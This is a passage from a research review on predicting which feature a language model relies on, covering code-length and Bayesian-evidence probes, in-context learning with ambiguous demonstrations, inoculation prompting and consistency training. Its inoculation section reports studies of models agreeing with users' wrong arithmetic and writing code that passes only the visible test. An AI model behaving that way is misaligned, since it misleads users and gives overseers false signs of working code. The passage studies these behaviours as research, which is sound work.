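Computing the evidence requires a representation, a type of probe, and a prior $\alpha(w)$ over the probe's weights $w$. As a formula, the evidence is

$$P(y_{1:n}\mid x_{1:n})=\int p(y_{1:n}\mid x_{1:n},w)\,\alpha(w)\,dw$$

By the chain rule of probability, the probability of several events is the probability of one, times the probability of the next given that one, and so on. If $D_{<i}$ stands for the first $i-1$ inputs and their labels, then

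$$P(y_{1:n}\mid x_{1:n})=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(y_i\mid x_i,D_{<i})$$

Taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$-\log_2 P(y_{1:n}\mid x_{1:n})=\sum_{i=1}^{n}-\log_2 P(y_i\mid x_i,D_{<i})$$

Each term is the loss, in bits, on one new label for a predictor that has learned from all the earlier ones. Its prediction is an average over weight settings:

$$P(y_i\mid x_i,D_{<i})=\int p(y_i\mid x_i,w)\,p(w\mid D_{<i})\,dw$$

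The distribution $p(w\mid D_{<i})$ is the posterior, the prior updated on the first $i-1$ labels. If Alice and Bob use this predictor to transmit the labels one at a time, their online code length is exactly the negative log evidence.

A simple probe shows that the two calculations agree. Suppose it does not use its input and has a single weight $w$, the probability of "yes", with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. If the first three labels are all "yes", the evidence is the average of $w^3$, which is 1/4, for a code length of 2 bits. Predicting one label at a time gives "yes" a probability of 1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4. The corresponding code lengths are 1, 0.58 and 0.42 bits, which also add up to 2.

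An ordinary trained probe uses one weight setting instead of averaging over weight settings, so its code length only approximates the evidence. He and Lin discuss the plug-in code, which always uses the best-fitting weights. In the example, the best-fitting weight after one "yes" is 1. A second "yes" would then take zero bits to encode, but a "no" would take infinitely many. Real probes are rarely that extreme, but Blier and Ollivier, and separately Lovering and colleagues, measured some codes that were longer because of overconfidence after a few examples. A trained probe's total code length also depends on the order of the examples, whereas the evidence does not, so Whitney and colleagues average over random samples.

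A trained predictor can also produce a shorter code than a Bayesian one with a badly chosen prior. He and Lin compressed images of handwritten digits with an approximately Bayesian code, which worked well only when the prior's standard deviation was close to 0.1. The code was shortest when they used no prior.

The variational code is never shorter than minus the log evidence. Bayes' rule gives, for any weight setting $w$,

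$$\log_2 P(y_{1:n}\mid x_{1:n})=\log_2 p(y_{1:n}\mid x_{1:n},w)+\log_2\alpha(w)-\log_2 p(w\mid D)$$

where $D$ is the whole dataset. Averaging this over the distribution $\beta$ that Alice sends, and rearranging, gives

$$L^{\text{var}}=-\log_2 P(y_{1:n}\mid x_{1:n})+\mathrm{KL}\big(\beta\,\|\,p(w\mid D)\big)$$

A Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative, so the variational code length is an upper bound, and it is exact only if $\beta$ equals the true posterior. In practice, $\beta$ is usually a Gaussian, which has one peak, while a neural network's posterior has many. This mismatch may be why the variational codes for whole image classifiers were so long.

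### Learning speed as an estimate of evidence

Lyle, Schut and colleagues (2020) used the chain rule in *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* to connect Bayesian evidence with training speed, meaning the number of examples a model needs before it predicts well. A model that learns quickly has low losses from early on, so the sum of its losses is small and its evidence is high.

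For linear regression, this gives a practical way to estimate the evidence. One draws starting weights from the prior, trains by gradient descent to convergence on the first $i-1$ examples, and records the loss on example $i$. Earlier work had shown that weights trained this way are random draws from the posterior. Lyle and colleagues prove that the summed losses are, on average, at least as large as minus the log evidence. The excess is the sum of the changes that each new example makes to the posterior. Averaging the predictions of several trained models before taking the logarithm reduces this excess. Lyle and colleagues tested the method on data with 15 informative inputs and 15 inputs of pure noise, and the estimates and the true evidence agreed on which inputs the best model should use.

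Another of their results bears more directly on which feature a model will use. Suppose several linear models each predict every example before training on it, and a final linear layer learns how to weight their predictions. Under certain conditions, the model with the highest estimated evidence gets the largest weight. If each model stands for a feature, this is close to a proof that a network will rely on the feature it can learn from the fewest examples.

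The conditions are demanding, however, because the models' errors must be uncorrelated and their predictions must match the labels equally well in a certain average sense. Features inside a network share layers, and fine-tuning usually repeats the same examples many times. Lyle and colleagues conjecture that something similar happens inside deep networks. In small convolutional networks trained on pictures of clothing, those with a lower sum of training losses tended to have a lower test loss, and training gave larger weights to the parts of the network with lower sums. They call this evidence preliminary, and they didn't test inputs on which two features disagree, so the experiments don't measure which feature a network relies on.

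Which model learns faster also depends on how speed is measured. According to *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), a smaller area under the curve guarantees only that a model reaches at least one level of accuracy sooner than the other. If the curves cross, the other model may reach a higher accuracy first.

### When the early losses dominate

In *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) dispute that faster-learning models have higher evidence. A model with a very broad prior may predict the first few examples very badly and then learn almost immediately. Those large early losses still count toward its evidence, which can therefore be lower than that of a slower model that started with better guesses.

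They illustrate this with 100 noisy points from a curve made of waves at nine frequencies. One model could use all nine frequencies and the other only the lowest three. After about 50 points, the nine-frequency model predicted new points better. But its early predictions were so poor that its log evidence on all 100 points was 28.9, against 53.8 for the simpler model. The simpler model would have had the higher evidence with up to 297 points. When they gave the larger model a prior under which high frequencies were likely to be weak, as they were in the true curve, it did well at every dataset size.

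They propose a conditional evidence that leaves out the first $m-1$ losses:

$$\sum_{i=m}^{n}\log P(y_i\mid x_i,D_{<i})$$

On the same 100 points with $m$ set to 85, this measure strongly favours the nine-frequency model. The equivalent for an online code would be to leave the early blocks out of the total code length.

Lotfi and colleagues aim to identify which model will predict best after training. The early losses may be more useful for predicting which of two features a model will use, because a network that learns one feature early gets little training pressure to learn the other. Dropping the early terms could therefore make forecasts of feature choice worse, though nobody seems to have tested this.

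*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) defends Bayesian evidence by citing a theorem that guarantees a model with high evidence will perform well on new data, provided the Bayesian calculation is done correctly. The guarantee covers only new data from the same source as the training data, so it doesn't extend to inputs on which two features disagree.

### Rankings that depend on the amount of data

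The evidence and the online code length both depend on how many labels they cover, and changing that number can reverse the ranking of two representations. Whitney and colleagues give an artificial example in which the label is the parity of some hidden bits, like the XOR feature but with more bits. One representation is a copy of the label with some random errors, and the other is the raw bits. The noisy copy gives better predictions when there are few examples, but its error rate limits its accuracy. With enough examples, a learner can work out the hidden rule and predict the label perfectly from the raw bits.

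The same effect appears with code lengths in an invented example. Each label for feature A always takes 0.3 bits, because the probe learns A immediately but never predicts it perfectly. Each of the first 200 labels for feature B takes 1 bit, and each later label takes 0.05 bits.

| Labels sent | A, total bits | B, total bits | Shorter code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 75 | 202.5 | A |
| 760 | 228 | 228 | Equal |
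| 1,000 | 300 | 240 | B |

After 200 labels, the probe for B predicts new labels better than the probe for A. Between 200 and 760 labels, B is therefore easier to extract as measured by test loss, while A is easier as measured by code length.

Changing the number of labels can reverse a forecast. Suppose A is the spurious feature and B the target. Their relative extractability is 75/202.5, or 0.37, when measured on 250 labels, and 300/240, or 1.25, on 1,000. A forecaster would predict from the 250 labels that the model will rely on A, and from the 1,000 that it will use B. Both forecasts could be right for an ideal learner, which would use A on a small training set and B on a large one. A forecaster should therefore measure both features on about as many examples as the fine-tuning set contains.

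The same reversals occur in real representations. Whitney and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech task on ELMo with different amounts of data. The code lengths in the table are in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

| ELMo layer | Code length, 461 labels | Code length, 474,838 labels | Surplus description length, 474,838 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 885 | 92,403 | More than 40,883 |
| 1 | 1,009 | 52,649 | 2,765 |
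| 2 | 1,018 | 65,469 | 7,070 |

Layer 0 has the shortest code with 461 labels but by far the longest once there is plenty of data. On handwritten digits, features from an autoencoder (a network trained to compress and reconstruct images) had the shortest code with 60 labels, but with 31,936 labels their code was more than twice as long as that of features from a network pretrained on photographs.

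The last column of the table shows the measure that Whitney and colleagues propose instead. The user chooses a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the loss at which a probe counts as good enough, and adds up only the loss above it:

$$\mathrm{SDL}(\varepsilon)=\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\max\big(0,\;L(i)-\varepsilon\big)$$

Here $L(i)$ is the expected loss on a new example after training on $i$ examples. Once the probe's loss falls below the tolerance, extra data add nothing to the sum, so the measure no longer depends on dataset size. If the data run out before then, the result is only a lower bound, as for layer 0. With 461 labels, all three layers have only lower bounds, so there is too little data to compare them.

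In the invented example, a tolerance of 0.1 bits gives B a surplus of 200 × 0.9 = 180 bits. A's surplus is infinite because its loss stays 0.2 bits above the tolerance for every label. With a tolerance of 0.4 bits, A has no surplus and B has 120 bits, so the ranking reverses. The measure therefore depends on the tolerance instead of the dataset size.

To compare representations, Whitney and colleagues suggest setting the tolerance to the validation loss of a large model trained on the raw data. The right tolerance is less clear when comparing two features, because one may be impossible to predict as accurately as the other. A reasonable choice might be the loss below which fine-tuning has little left to gain.

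### Choosing the probe by its evidence

All the measures above depend on the probe. The method in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* treats each combination of a representation and a probe as a single model and computes its evidence. The score of a representation $R$ is the highest evidence it reaches with any probe:

$$\text{score}(R)=\max_{\text{probe}}\;P\big(y_{1:n}\mid R(x_{1:n}),\text{probe}\big)$$

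The candidates were linear probes and networks with one or two hidden layers of 100 units, and the strength of the penalty on large weights was also adjustable. A flexible probe can fit many possible sets of labels, so it gives each set a low probability and is chosen only if it predicts the actual labels much better than a simple probe.

The researchers ran 28 tasks, most of them on words or pairs of words in six languages. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector built from fragments of its spelling. Although fastText ignores the rest of the sentence, it had higher evidence than BERT for predicting a word's tense and for every word-level task in Turkish. BERT had higher evidence for grammatical case in all the other languages and for naming the grammatical relation between two words. The researchers believe fastText does well in Turkish because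 Turkish words express grammar through strings of endings, which appear in the spelling fragments.

Random vectors never had higher evidence than pretrained ones, so the method avoids the problem that led Hewitt and Liang to introduce control tasks. On the word-level tasks, the best probe was usually nonlinear, except on random vectors. This matters for comparing features because a linear probe can make a feature look hard to extract when a small network would learn it easily. Even linear probes could overfit. When the penalty on large weights was too weak, a linear probe predicting German part-of-speech tags from BERT did much worse on test data than on training data, and its evidence was also lower.

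The sentence-level tasks were less informative. T5 had the highest Bayesian evidence on all four, but on two of them, answering yes-or-no questions and recognising entailment, no representation did much better than random vectors. The researchers suspect that averaging a passage's word vectors works badly for these tasks. Forecasts based on these frozen averages might miss abilities that fine-tuning would bring out.

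The researchers compared several representations on the same labels. To forecast which feature a model will use, one would instead compare the labels of the two features on a fixed representation. The formula allows this, but they did not try it or fine-tune any models to check such a forecast.

Exact evidence takes too much computation for neural probes, so the probing study used the Laplace approximation, which fits a bell curve around the trained weights. Lotfi and colleagues tested this approximation on 25 image classifiers. With a strong prior, networks with higher estimated evidence tended to be more accurate on test images. As the prior became weaker, the correlation turned increasingly negative, although the prior had little effect on accuracy itself. The correlation became positive again when they chose the prior's strength by maximising the evidence, at least if each layer had its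 own prior strength. The probing study also tuned its prior by maximising the evidence, and its probes were much smaller than these classifiers, so the mismatch between estimated evidence and accuracy is probably less severe there.

### A case for plain accuracy

Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, argue that the problems with accuracy come largely from the test data. They examined 17 datasets of the kind that Tenney and colleagues used to probe BERT. In the part-of-speech corpus from Hewitt and Liang's experiments, 97% of the test words also appear in the training data with only one tag, so a probe can get them right by memorising.

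Ray Choudhury and Kalra removed these words from the test set and compared pretrained BERT with a BERT that had random weights. With a small nonlinear probe, pretrained BERT's lead grew from about 14 percentage points to 35 (84% against 49%). The lead also grew in most of the other datasets where many test items could be memorised. It stayed small for predicting whether two words have a direct grammatical link, where a linear probe on the same corpus scored 64% with pretrained BERT and 63% with the random one.

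They conclude that code-length probes aren't inherently better at showing what a model encodes. For a simple probe with $p$ weights and a large dataset of $n$ examples, they use a standard approximation in which the cost of describing the probe is

$$\frac{p}{2}\log_2 n$$

This part of the code has the same length whichever representation the probe reads, so a shorter total code only means that the probe fits the labels better, which accuracy could also show.

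The formula does not seem to describe real probes, though. A linear probe from BERT's 768 numbers to 45 tags has about 34,600 weights. With 950,028 training words, the formula gives about 344 kilobits for describing the probe alone. Voita and Titov's online codes for the same data took 96 to 173 kilobits in total, even with a larger probe. The formula evidently overstates the description length, perhaps because most of the weights barely matter, so the true length may differ between representations.

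Ray Choudhury and Kalra's conclusion is still plausible for comparing representations, since in the MiniBERTas total code length mostly followed the probe's final loss. They say they don't intend a general criticism of code-length probing. They did not compare two features of the same model, the case in which Lovering and colleagues found that accuracy failed and code length worked.

### Predicting fine-tuning scores from probes

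Probe accuracy may help forecast how well a model will do after fine-tuning. *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing* (2022) describes a test on 25 models. Five were existing language models, including RoBERTa and ALBERT, and the researchers made the other 20 by training four of these further on scrambled text for different lengths of time. They probed all 12 layers for seven properties, such as the tense of the main verb, which gave 84 accuracies per model. They then used linear regression to predict the models' scores on six language-understanding tasks after fine-tuning from these accuracies.

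With three of the 84 accuracies, the prediction error was 42% to 81% lower than with three columns of random numbers, depending on the task. But for each task, the researchers tried all of the more than 95,000 possible combinations of three accuracies and reported the best. With only 25 models, some combinations would look good by chance, so the results without this search are a safer guide. Using all 12 layers for a single property reduced the error by about 40% on average, but the results ranged from a 79% reduction to a 20% increase. The 25 models also belong to only five families, so the study doesn't show how well the method would work on a new kind of model.

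The advantage of probing is that it takes less computing time. Fine-tuning on the six tasks took about 30 hours on a graphics processor (GPU), while probing took 0.7 GPU hours and 1.3 hours on an ordinary processor.

Accurately predicting a fine-tuned model's score doesn't show which feature the model will use. For example, McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT models had nearly the same ordinary scores but differed widely in how much they relied on word overlap, so predicting their scores would not have distinguished them.

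### What each measure needs, costs and predicts

For language models, most of the evidence on feature choice comes from measurements made by fine-tuning the whole model, either the online code or the area under the loss curve. The table compares these with the other measures. All of the measures need examples in which the two features disagree.

| Measure | What it needs | Cost | What it has predicted |
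|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy on a frozen model | A choice of probe, and test data that it can't solve by memorising | Lowest, with one probe per feature and layer | Fine-tuning scores, partly. The preferred feature in two pairs for image networks. Not RoBERTa's choices between features it could learn |
| Online code length on a frozen model | A choice of probe, blocks and dataset size | About ten rounds of probe training per feature | Separates real tags from random ones. Apparently untested as a forecast of feature choice |
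| Online code length with the whole model trained | A choice of blocks and dataset size | About ten rounds of fine-tuning per feature | How much contrary evidence BERT, RoBERTa and T5 need, and less reliably GPT-2. Also GPT-2's choices when trained with rewards |
| Area under the loss curve with the whole model trained | Held-out examples of each feature | Less than the online code | Similar to the online code, but better for T5 and worse for BERT |
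| Variational code length | A prior over the probe's weights | One longer round of probe training per feature | Agrees with the online code on real and random tags. Apparently untested on feature choice |
| Surplus description length | A tolerance, and enough data to reach it | Similar to the online code on a frozen model. About an hour on one GPU for ELMo | Gives rankings of representations that don't change with more data. Apparently untested on feature choice |
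| Evidence, by the Laplace approximation | A prior and a family of probes | Training each candidate probe, plus an estimate of the loss's curvature | Ranks pretrained representations above random ones. Its relation to test accuracy depends on the prior. Apparently untested on feature choice |
| Conditional evidence | A prior, and a number of early examples to leave out | Similar to the evidence, and easier to estimate by sampling | Test accuracy of 25 image classifiers, with strong or weak priors. Apparently untested on feature choice |

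## Large language models given ambiguous examples

Nearly all the successful predictions of which feature a language model will use concern BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-2. Much larger models may already favour meaning over surface form so strongly that there is little left to predict. They can also do in-context learning, which means reading a few labelled examples, called demonstrations, in the prompt and then labelling a new input with no change to their weights. Because there are so few demonstrations, they usually fit more than one rule.

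Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, gave GPT-3 prompts with 16 demonstrations, eight labelled 1 and eight labelled 0. Either of two features predicted every label. For example, every positive review might end in an exclamation mark and every negative one in a full stop. They tested the model on 1,200 inputs where the features disagreed, such as a positive review ending in a full stop, and measured the percentage of answers that followed each feature. A result of 50% for each means no preference.

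The models tested were the original GPT-3 and a version trained further to follow instructions. The table gives the share of answers that followed the label people would normally use for the task.

| Usual label | Competing feature | GPT-3 | Instruction-tuned GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review | Final punctuation mark | 98.3% | 99.1% |
| Sentiment of a review | Length | 98.4% | 98.6% |
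| Sentiment of a review | Film or restaurant review | 56.1% | 92.4% |
| Entailment | Word overlap | 30.5% | 60.8% |
| Entailment | Genre of the text | 11.5% | 65.9% |
| Answer to a yes-or-no question | All the question's words appear in the passage | 41.1% | 71.3% |
| Toxicity of a comment | Length | 36.6% | 45.9% |
| Toxicity of a comment | Race mentioned | 53.0% | 50.9% |

Both models strongly preferred sentiment to surface features. On entailment, the original GPT-3 usually followed word overlap, as BERT did after fine-tuning, but the instruction-tuned version leaned toward meaning. Si and colleagues suspect that its instruction tuning included similar tasks. So a preference for meaning depends on the task and the model's later training as well as its size.

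### What an instruction can change

In another condition, Si and colleagues put an instruction to use the competing feature before the demonstrations. In a third, they replaced half of the demonstrations with contrary examples, in which the two features disagreed and the label followed the competing one. The table shows how often the instruction-tuned model then followed the competing feature.

| Task and competing feature | Ambiguous examples only | With an instruction | With eight contrary examples |
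|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment: film or restaurant | 7.6% | 98.9% | 99.3% |
| Sentiment: length | 1.4% | 18.9% | 23.9% |
| Sentiment: punctuation | 0.9% | about 15% | 2.0% |
| Entailment: genre | 34.1% | 75.8% | 75.7% |
| Entailment: negation word | 34.7% | 63.4% | 35.4% |
| Entailment: word overlap | 39.2% | 35.4% | 51.9% |

One instruction reversed the model's choice between sentiment and the type of review, but hardly any instruction or evidence could make it use punctuation. Instructions had much less effect on the original GPT-3 and, averaged over all the competing features, made it slightly less likely to use the feature named in the instruction.

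In the punctuation experiment, the model followed sentiment 98% of the time even though half of the demonstrations contradicted the sentiment rule. Fine-tuning gave a very different result in one of the RoBERTa-base experiments, where ten contrary sentences among 10,000 were enough to change the rule the model used. Si and colleagues suggest that in-context learning may work partly by recognising a familiar task from the examples.

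Si and colleagues ran no equivalent of Warstadt and colleagues' control tasks, so GPT-3 may have been unable to use punctuation, or may have preferred sentiment even though it could use punctuation. They suspect that features such as word overlap are hard for the models to recognise. They ran the experiments in January 2023, and the results don't show which features current models would use.

### Fine-tuning larger models on ambiguous data

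Larger models still use the shared-words shortcut after fine-tuning. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) on 1,000 MNLI pairs. Both scored at least 92% on ordinary MNLI pairs and over 99% on the HANS pairs where the shortcuts give the right answer. On the HANS pairs where the shortcuts give the wrong answer, Llama scored 39.2% and Qwen 45.1%, both below chance. It is hard to tell from these scores how much models have improved since BERT, because BERT's 16% was for only one of the three kinds of pair in HANS and followed training on nearly 400 times as much data.

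GPT-3 preferred sentiment to nearly every other feature in the prompting experiments, but fine-tuning can still shift a model away from it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. They selected the training reviews so that those mentioning ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and the others 0, 1 or 2. Each review came with tags naming the topics it mentioned, which made the pattern easier to pick up. In the test reviews the correlation was reversed, so a model that relied on ambiance would lose accuracy.

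Two rules fit every training example. One scores the review by its sentiment alone. The other uses ambiance to tell whether the score is high or low, then sentiment to choose within that range, for example between 3 and 4. The data are not ambiguous in quite the usual sense, because ambiance alone does not determine the score. Llama was less accurate on the reversed test after ordinary fine-tuning than after fine-tuning on data without the correlation, so it evidently learned something like the second rule.

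GPT-3 had followed sentiment in about 98% of cases when the competing feature was the presence of a word such as "food". The two experiments also differ in model, tags and number of possible labels, so fine-tuning may not explain the whole difference.

Training a model further on its own answers does not reliably remove its reliance on a shortcut. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, induced the same ambiance correlation in seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, then applied consistency training, which pushes a model to agree with itself across different samples or wordings. Some of these methods fine-tune the model on labels it generated. Errors due to the correlation became rarer in only half of 173 runs, and each label-generating method changed the error rate by less than four percentage points on average. A model that scores reviews by ambiance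 will presumably label them the same way, so its own labels add no evidence against the shortcut.

### Inoculation prompting

Wichers and colleagues found that describing the unwanted rule during training, which they call inoculation prompting, makes the model less likely to use it afterwards. For the restaurant reviews, they added a sentence such as "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews" to every training prompt and removed it for the test. With the best of six such sentences, the model recovered most of the accuracy it had lost to the correlation. Even the worst sentence worked substantially better than training as usual and adding a warning only at test time.

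The content of the sentence mattered. Sentences about food or shoe size, which were unrelated to the correlation, worked much less well. Describing the correlation worked better than telling the model to give ambiance reviews a higher score.

The proposed explanation is that a model already doing what the training data reward has little left to learn. Wichers and colleagues sketch this as an equation for any trait that can be scored, such as reliance on ambiance:

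$$T_{\text{after}}=T_{\text{before}}+k\,\big(T^{*}-T_{s}\big)$$

Here $T_{\text{before}}$ and $T_{\text{after}}$ are the levels of the trait before and after training, both measured without the added sentence. $T_s$ is its level before training when the sentence is in the prompt, $T^*$ is the level the training data reward, and $k$ is the share of the change that carries over when the sentence is removed.

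Suppose the training data reward a trait level of $T^* = 80$, and the untrained model shows 10 without the sentence and 60 with it. Training with the sentence then has to raise the trait by only 20 points. If nine tenths of that increase carries over when the sentence is removed ($k = 0.9$), the model ends at 28, whereas training without the sentence would take it to 80. The equation assumes that training always reaches $T^*$, which real training may not. In a toy experiment on GPT-4.1 mini with traits such as brevity and optimism, $k$ was close to 1 and somewhat lower where the effects were large.

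The same experiment also showed that the method can suppress the wanted feature. The researchers trained the model on replies that were both empathetic and playful, and asked for playfulness in the training prompt so that the model would learn only empathy. The model learned neither, because asking for a playful reply already makes the reply more empathetic. Inoculation therefore works best when the prompt can bring out the unwanted feature without the wanted one.

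Inoculation also makes the model's use of the ambiance rule depend on the prompt instead of erasing the rule. When the test prompt described the rule, the inoculated model relied on ambiance more than a normally trained model did.

### Elicitation as a forecast

The equation predicts that the more strongly a sentence brings out the unwanted behaviour in the untrained model, the less of that behaviour the model will learn when the sentence is in the training prompts. Someone choosing among sentences can therefore try each one on the untrained model, without a probe, which takes much less compute than fine-tuning a model with each.

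For the reviews, Wichers and colleagues measured elicitation as the untrained model's accuracy on reviews that fit the ambiance correlation minus its accuracy on reviews that reverse it. They compared this with the model's accuracy on the reversed reviews after training. They ran similar comparisons for three other behaviours: abusive replies to Reddit posts, agreement with a user's wrong arithmetic, and code written only to pass the test the model has been shown.

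The table gives the reported correlations. The last column gives a standard approximation to the 95% interval, assuming each training prompt the researchers list is one data point.

| Unwanted behaviour | Model | Training prompts | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relying on ambiance | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 9 | 0.90 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| Abusive replies | Qwen 2 7B | 9 | 0.69 | 0.05 to 0.93 |
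| Agreeing with wrong answers | Gemma 2B Instruct | 21 | 0.57 | 0.18 to 0.80 |
| Code that passes only the visible test | Mixtral Instruct | 9 | 0.57 | −0.15 to 0.90 |
| Code that passes only the visible test | Qwen 2 7B | 9 | None: no prompt elicited the behaviour | – |

Only the ambiance result is strong. A correlation of 0.57 means that elicitation accounts for about a third of the variation, and the interval for Mixtral includes zero.

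Even the 0.90 correlation probably overstates how much the forecast adds. The data include neutral and irrelevant prompts, which neither elicit the behavior nor protect against it. The difference between these prompts and the relevant ones can produce a high correlation by itself. People can already guess that an irrelevant prompt, such as one about shoe size, will not help. The forecast would be useful for ranking the relevant prompts, but Wichers and colleagues report no separate correlation for those.

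For individual prompts, the prediction failed in both directions. In the arithmetic task, three prompts elicited a lot of agreement with wrong answers but inoculated poorly. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, but the same sentence with "Respond" instead of "Behave" was far less effective. An example of cheating code elicited no cheating from Mixtral but still inoculated well. The Qwen 2 coding model ignored all the instructions before training, probably because it had not been instruction-tuned, but training with them still reduced the cheating.

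The forecast is good at eliminating candidates. In the arithmetic task, every sentence that elicited no extra agreement also failed as an inoculation. The forecast predicts something narrower than Lovering and colleagues' ratio does. It compares several sentences for one unwanted behaviour that the researchers have already identified, and it does not predict which feature the model would use if the training prompts mentioned neither.

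### Stating the intended rule

If naming the unwanted rule in the training prompt stops a model from learning it, naming the intended rule there may also fail to teach it. Gao and colleagues tested this with AmbiMath, a set of 200 training problems that all fit two rules. In each problem, the first input is 2 less than the answer and the second is 2 more, as in $f(13,17)=15$, so a model can either add 2 to the first input or subtract 2 from the second. On a test problem such as $f(17,5)$, the first rule gives 19 and the second gives 3.

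With ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B followed the first rule on 65.3% of test problems and the second on 34.7%. The rules differ in the position of the input, the operation, and how the numbers are written (Chinese numerals for the first input, English words for the second). Any of these differences could have caused the preference for the first rule.

The researchers then added a sentence to the training prompts stating which input to use, either by its position or by its language. They left this sentence out of the test prompts. The table shows how often the model followed the stated rule.

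| Training method | "First" | "Second" | "Chinese" | "English" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule stated | 65.3% | 34.7% | 65.3% | 34.7% |
| Rule stated in the training prompt | 54.2% | 51.6% | 56.3% | 36.8% |
| Contrastive loss | 96.3% | 100.0% | 96.8% | 97.4% |

Stating a rule in the training prompt did not reliably make the models prefer it. The average over the four columns was 49.7%, against 50.0% with no rule stated. When the rule was also stated at test time, the models followed it in 57% to 81% of cases, so they had partly learned to obey a stated rule but not to prefer that rule without the statement. The inoculation equation predicts that naming a rule makes the model learn less of it, which happened for "first" and "Chinese" but not for "second" and "English".

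The contrastive loss in the last row did break the tie. It uses each training problem three times, once as it is, once with a sentence stating the intended rule, and once with a sentence stating the wrong rule. The total loss is

$$L=L_0+\lambda\,(L_{+}-\gamma L_{-})$$

where $L_0$, $L_{+}$ and $L_{-}$ are the losses on the three versions, $\lambda$ sets the weight of the stated rules, and $\gamma$ is 0.1. The minus sign penalises the model for giving the correct answer after reading the wrong rule. Changing it to a plus, so that the model trains normally on all three versions, lowered the score to between 60% and 96%, depending on the column.

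It is not obvious why this works, because both rules give the same answer on every training problem. A model that perfectly followed the wrong rule would still answer correctly and be penalised for it. Gao and colleagues say their analysis doesn't fully explain the effect. On the HANS pairs where the shortcuts fail, the same method raised Llama's accuracy only from 39.2% to 47.5%, so it is much less effective when the shortcut comes from ordinary text.

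### Sentence patterns that stand in for topics

Real training data may fit a second rule that nobody has noticed. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied one such case, in which questions on the same topic tend to share a grammatical pattern. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 facts from Wikipedia, such as which country a place is in. Each kind of fact had its own fixed sequence of parts of speech, and the wording was deliberately vague, so the pattern and the topic always went together.

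| Test sentence | 1 billion: usual / other pattern | 7 billion: usual / other pattern | 13 billion: usual / other pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 0.93 / 0.42 | 0.92 / 0.51 | 0.94 / 0.40 |
| Key words replaced by antonyms | 0.90 / 0.41 | 0.90 / 0.49 | 0.93 / 0.56 |
| Random words with the same parts of speech | 0.24 / 0.25 | 0.22 / 0.27 | 0.13 / 0.24 |

The models' accuracy roughly halved when a fact appeared in another topic's usual pattern, and the largest model did no better than the smallest. Replacing the key words with their opposites hardly changed accuracy as long as the pattern was the usual one for the topic.

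Shaib and colleagues conclude that the models rely on syntax, but the last row does not quite fit that conclusion. By their criteria, a model that relies on syntax should also do well with random words in the right grammatical slots, and these models did not. The models may have learned a mixture of familiar wording and sentence pattern, which a forecaster comparing only "topic" with "syntax" would miss.

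They also looked for the effect in models they had not trained. After they replaced key words in the prompts with synonyms, GPT-4o's accuracy on classifying the sentiment of posts was 0.69 for prompt patterns they counted as familiar and 0.36 for those they counted as unfamiliar. But they counted a pattern as familiar if the model had answered correctly with the original wording, so any model that is sensitive to phrasing would show some gap. They call the GPT-4o results speculative because they can't confirm what OpenAI trained it on.

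### What a probe would have to capture

None of these researchers measured how extractable the competing features were. Si and colleagues cite Lovering and colleagues and say that extending extractability to in-context learning is not straightforward.

Gao and colleagues came closest to an internal measurement, by checking during training which of the two AmbiMath rules the model's updates pointed towards. After one pass through the data, the updates in ordinary fine-tuning pointed towards the second rule, and the model followed the first on only 1.5% of test problems. In the main results, however, ordinary fine-tuning ended at 65.3% for the first rule. If the two sets of runs are comparable, a prediction made from the early updates would have been wrong.

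A code length computed from the weights gives each feature one fixed number, so it cannot predict a choice that the prompt reverses. With the same weights, GPT-3 followed sentiment in 92% of cases under one instruction and the type of review in 99% under another, though both features were presumably easy to extract each time. A useful measurement would therefore have to include the instruction and be taken where the model produces its answer. It would also have to measure how easily the model can turn a feature into the required label, which requires more than detecting the feature.

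In-context learning offers a cheap way to do this, because the model predicts each label after reading the earlier ones, just as Bob does in the online code. With a prompt $s$ and $n$ demonstrations, the code length of a feature's labels would be

$$L_s=\sum_{i=1}^{n}-\log_2 p\big(y_i\mid s,\,x_1,y_1,\dots,x_{i-1},y_{i-1},\,x_i\big)$$

One would compute this without any training, using examples where sentiment and the competing feature disagree, once with labels that follow sentiment and once with labels that follow the competing feature. The result would depend on the order of the demonstrations and the label words, both of which are known to affect in-context learning, so one would have to average over several orders and sets of label words.

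For inoculation, the forecast would have to be reversed. A sentence that describes the ambiance rule should shorten that rule's code while it is in the prompt, but the model relies on ambiance less once the sentence is removed. A forecaster would therefore need to measure each feature twice, once with the training prompt and once with the prompt the model will see in use. Elicitation before training is a rough version of the first measurement, so computing a code length would be worth the extra effort only if it ranked the relevant sentences better.

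## Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels

When labels come from an unreliable source, the feature that the designer wants a model to use predicts the labels less well than a rival feature does. Suppose a small model that is right 70% of the time labels the training data for a large one. The large model could learn to give the true answer, which matches 70% of the labels, or to copy the small model's answers, which match all of them. In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their makers intend, the true answer is called the intended concept and the small model's answer is called a proxy for it. Training on such labels works only if the true answer is so much easier for the large model to use that it learns to give it despite the worse match. In Hermann and colleagues' images, models sometimes relied on the larger shape in this way, even though it predicted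 the labels less well.

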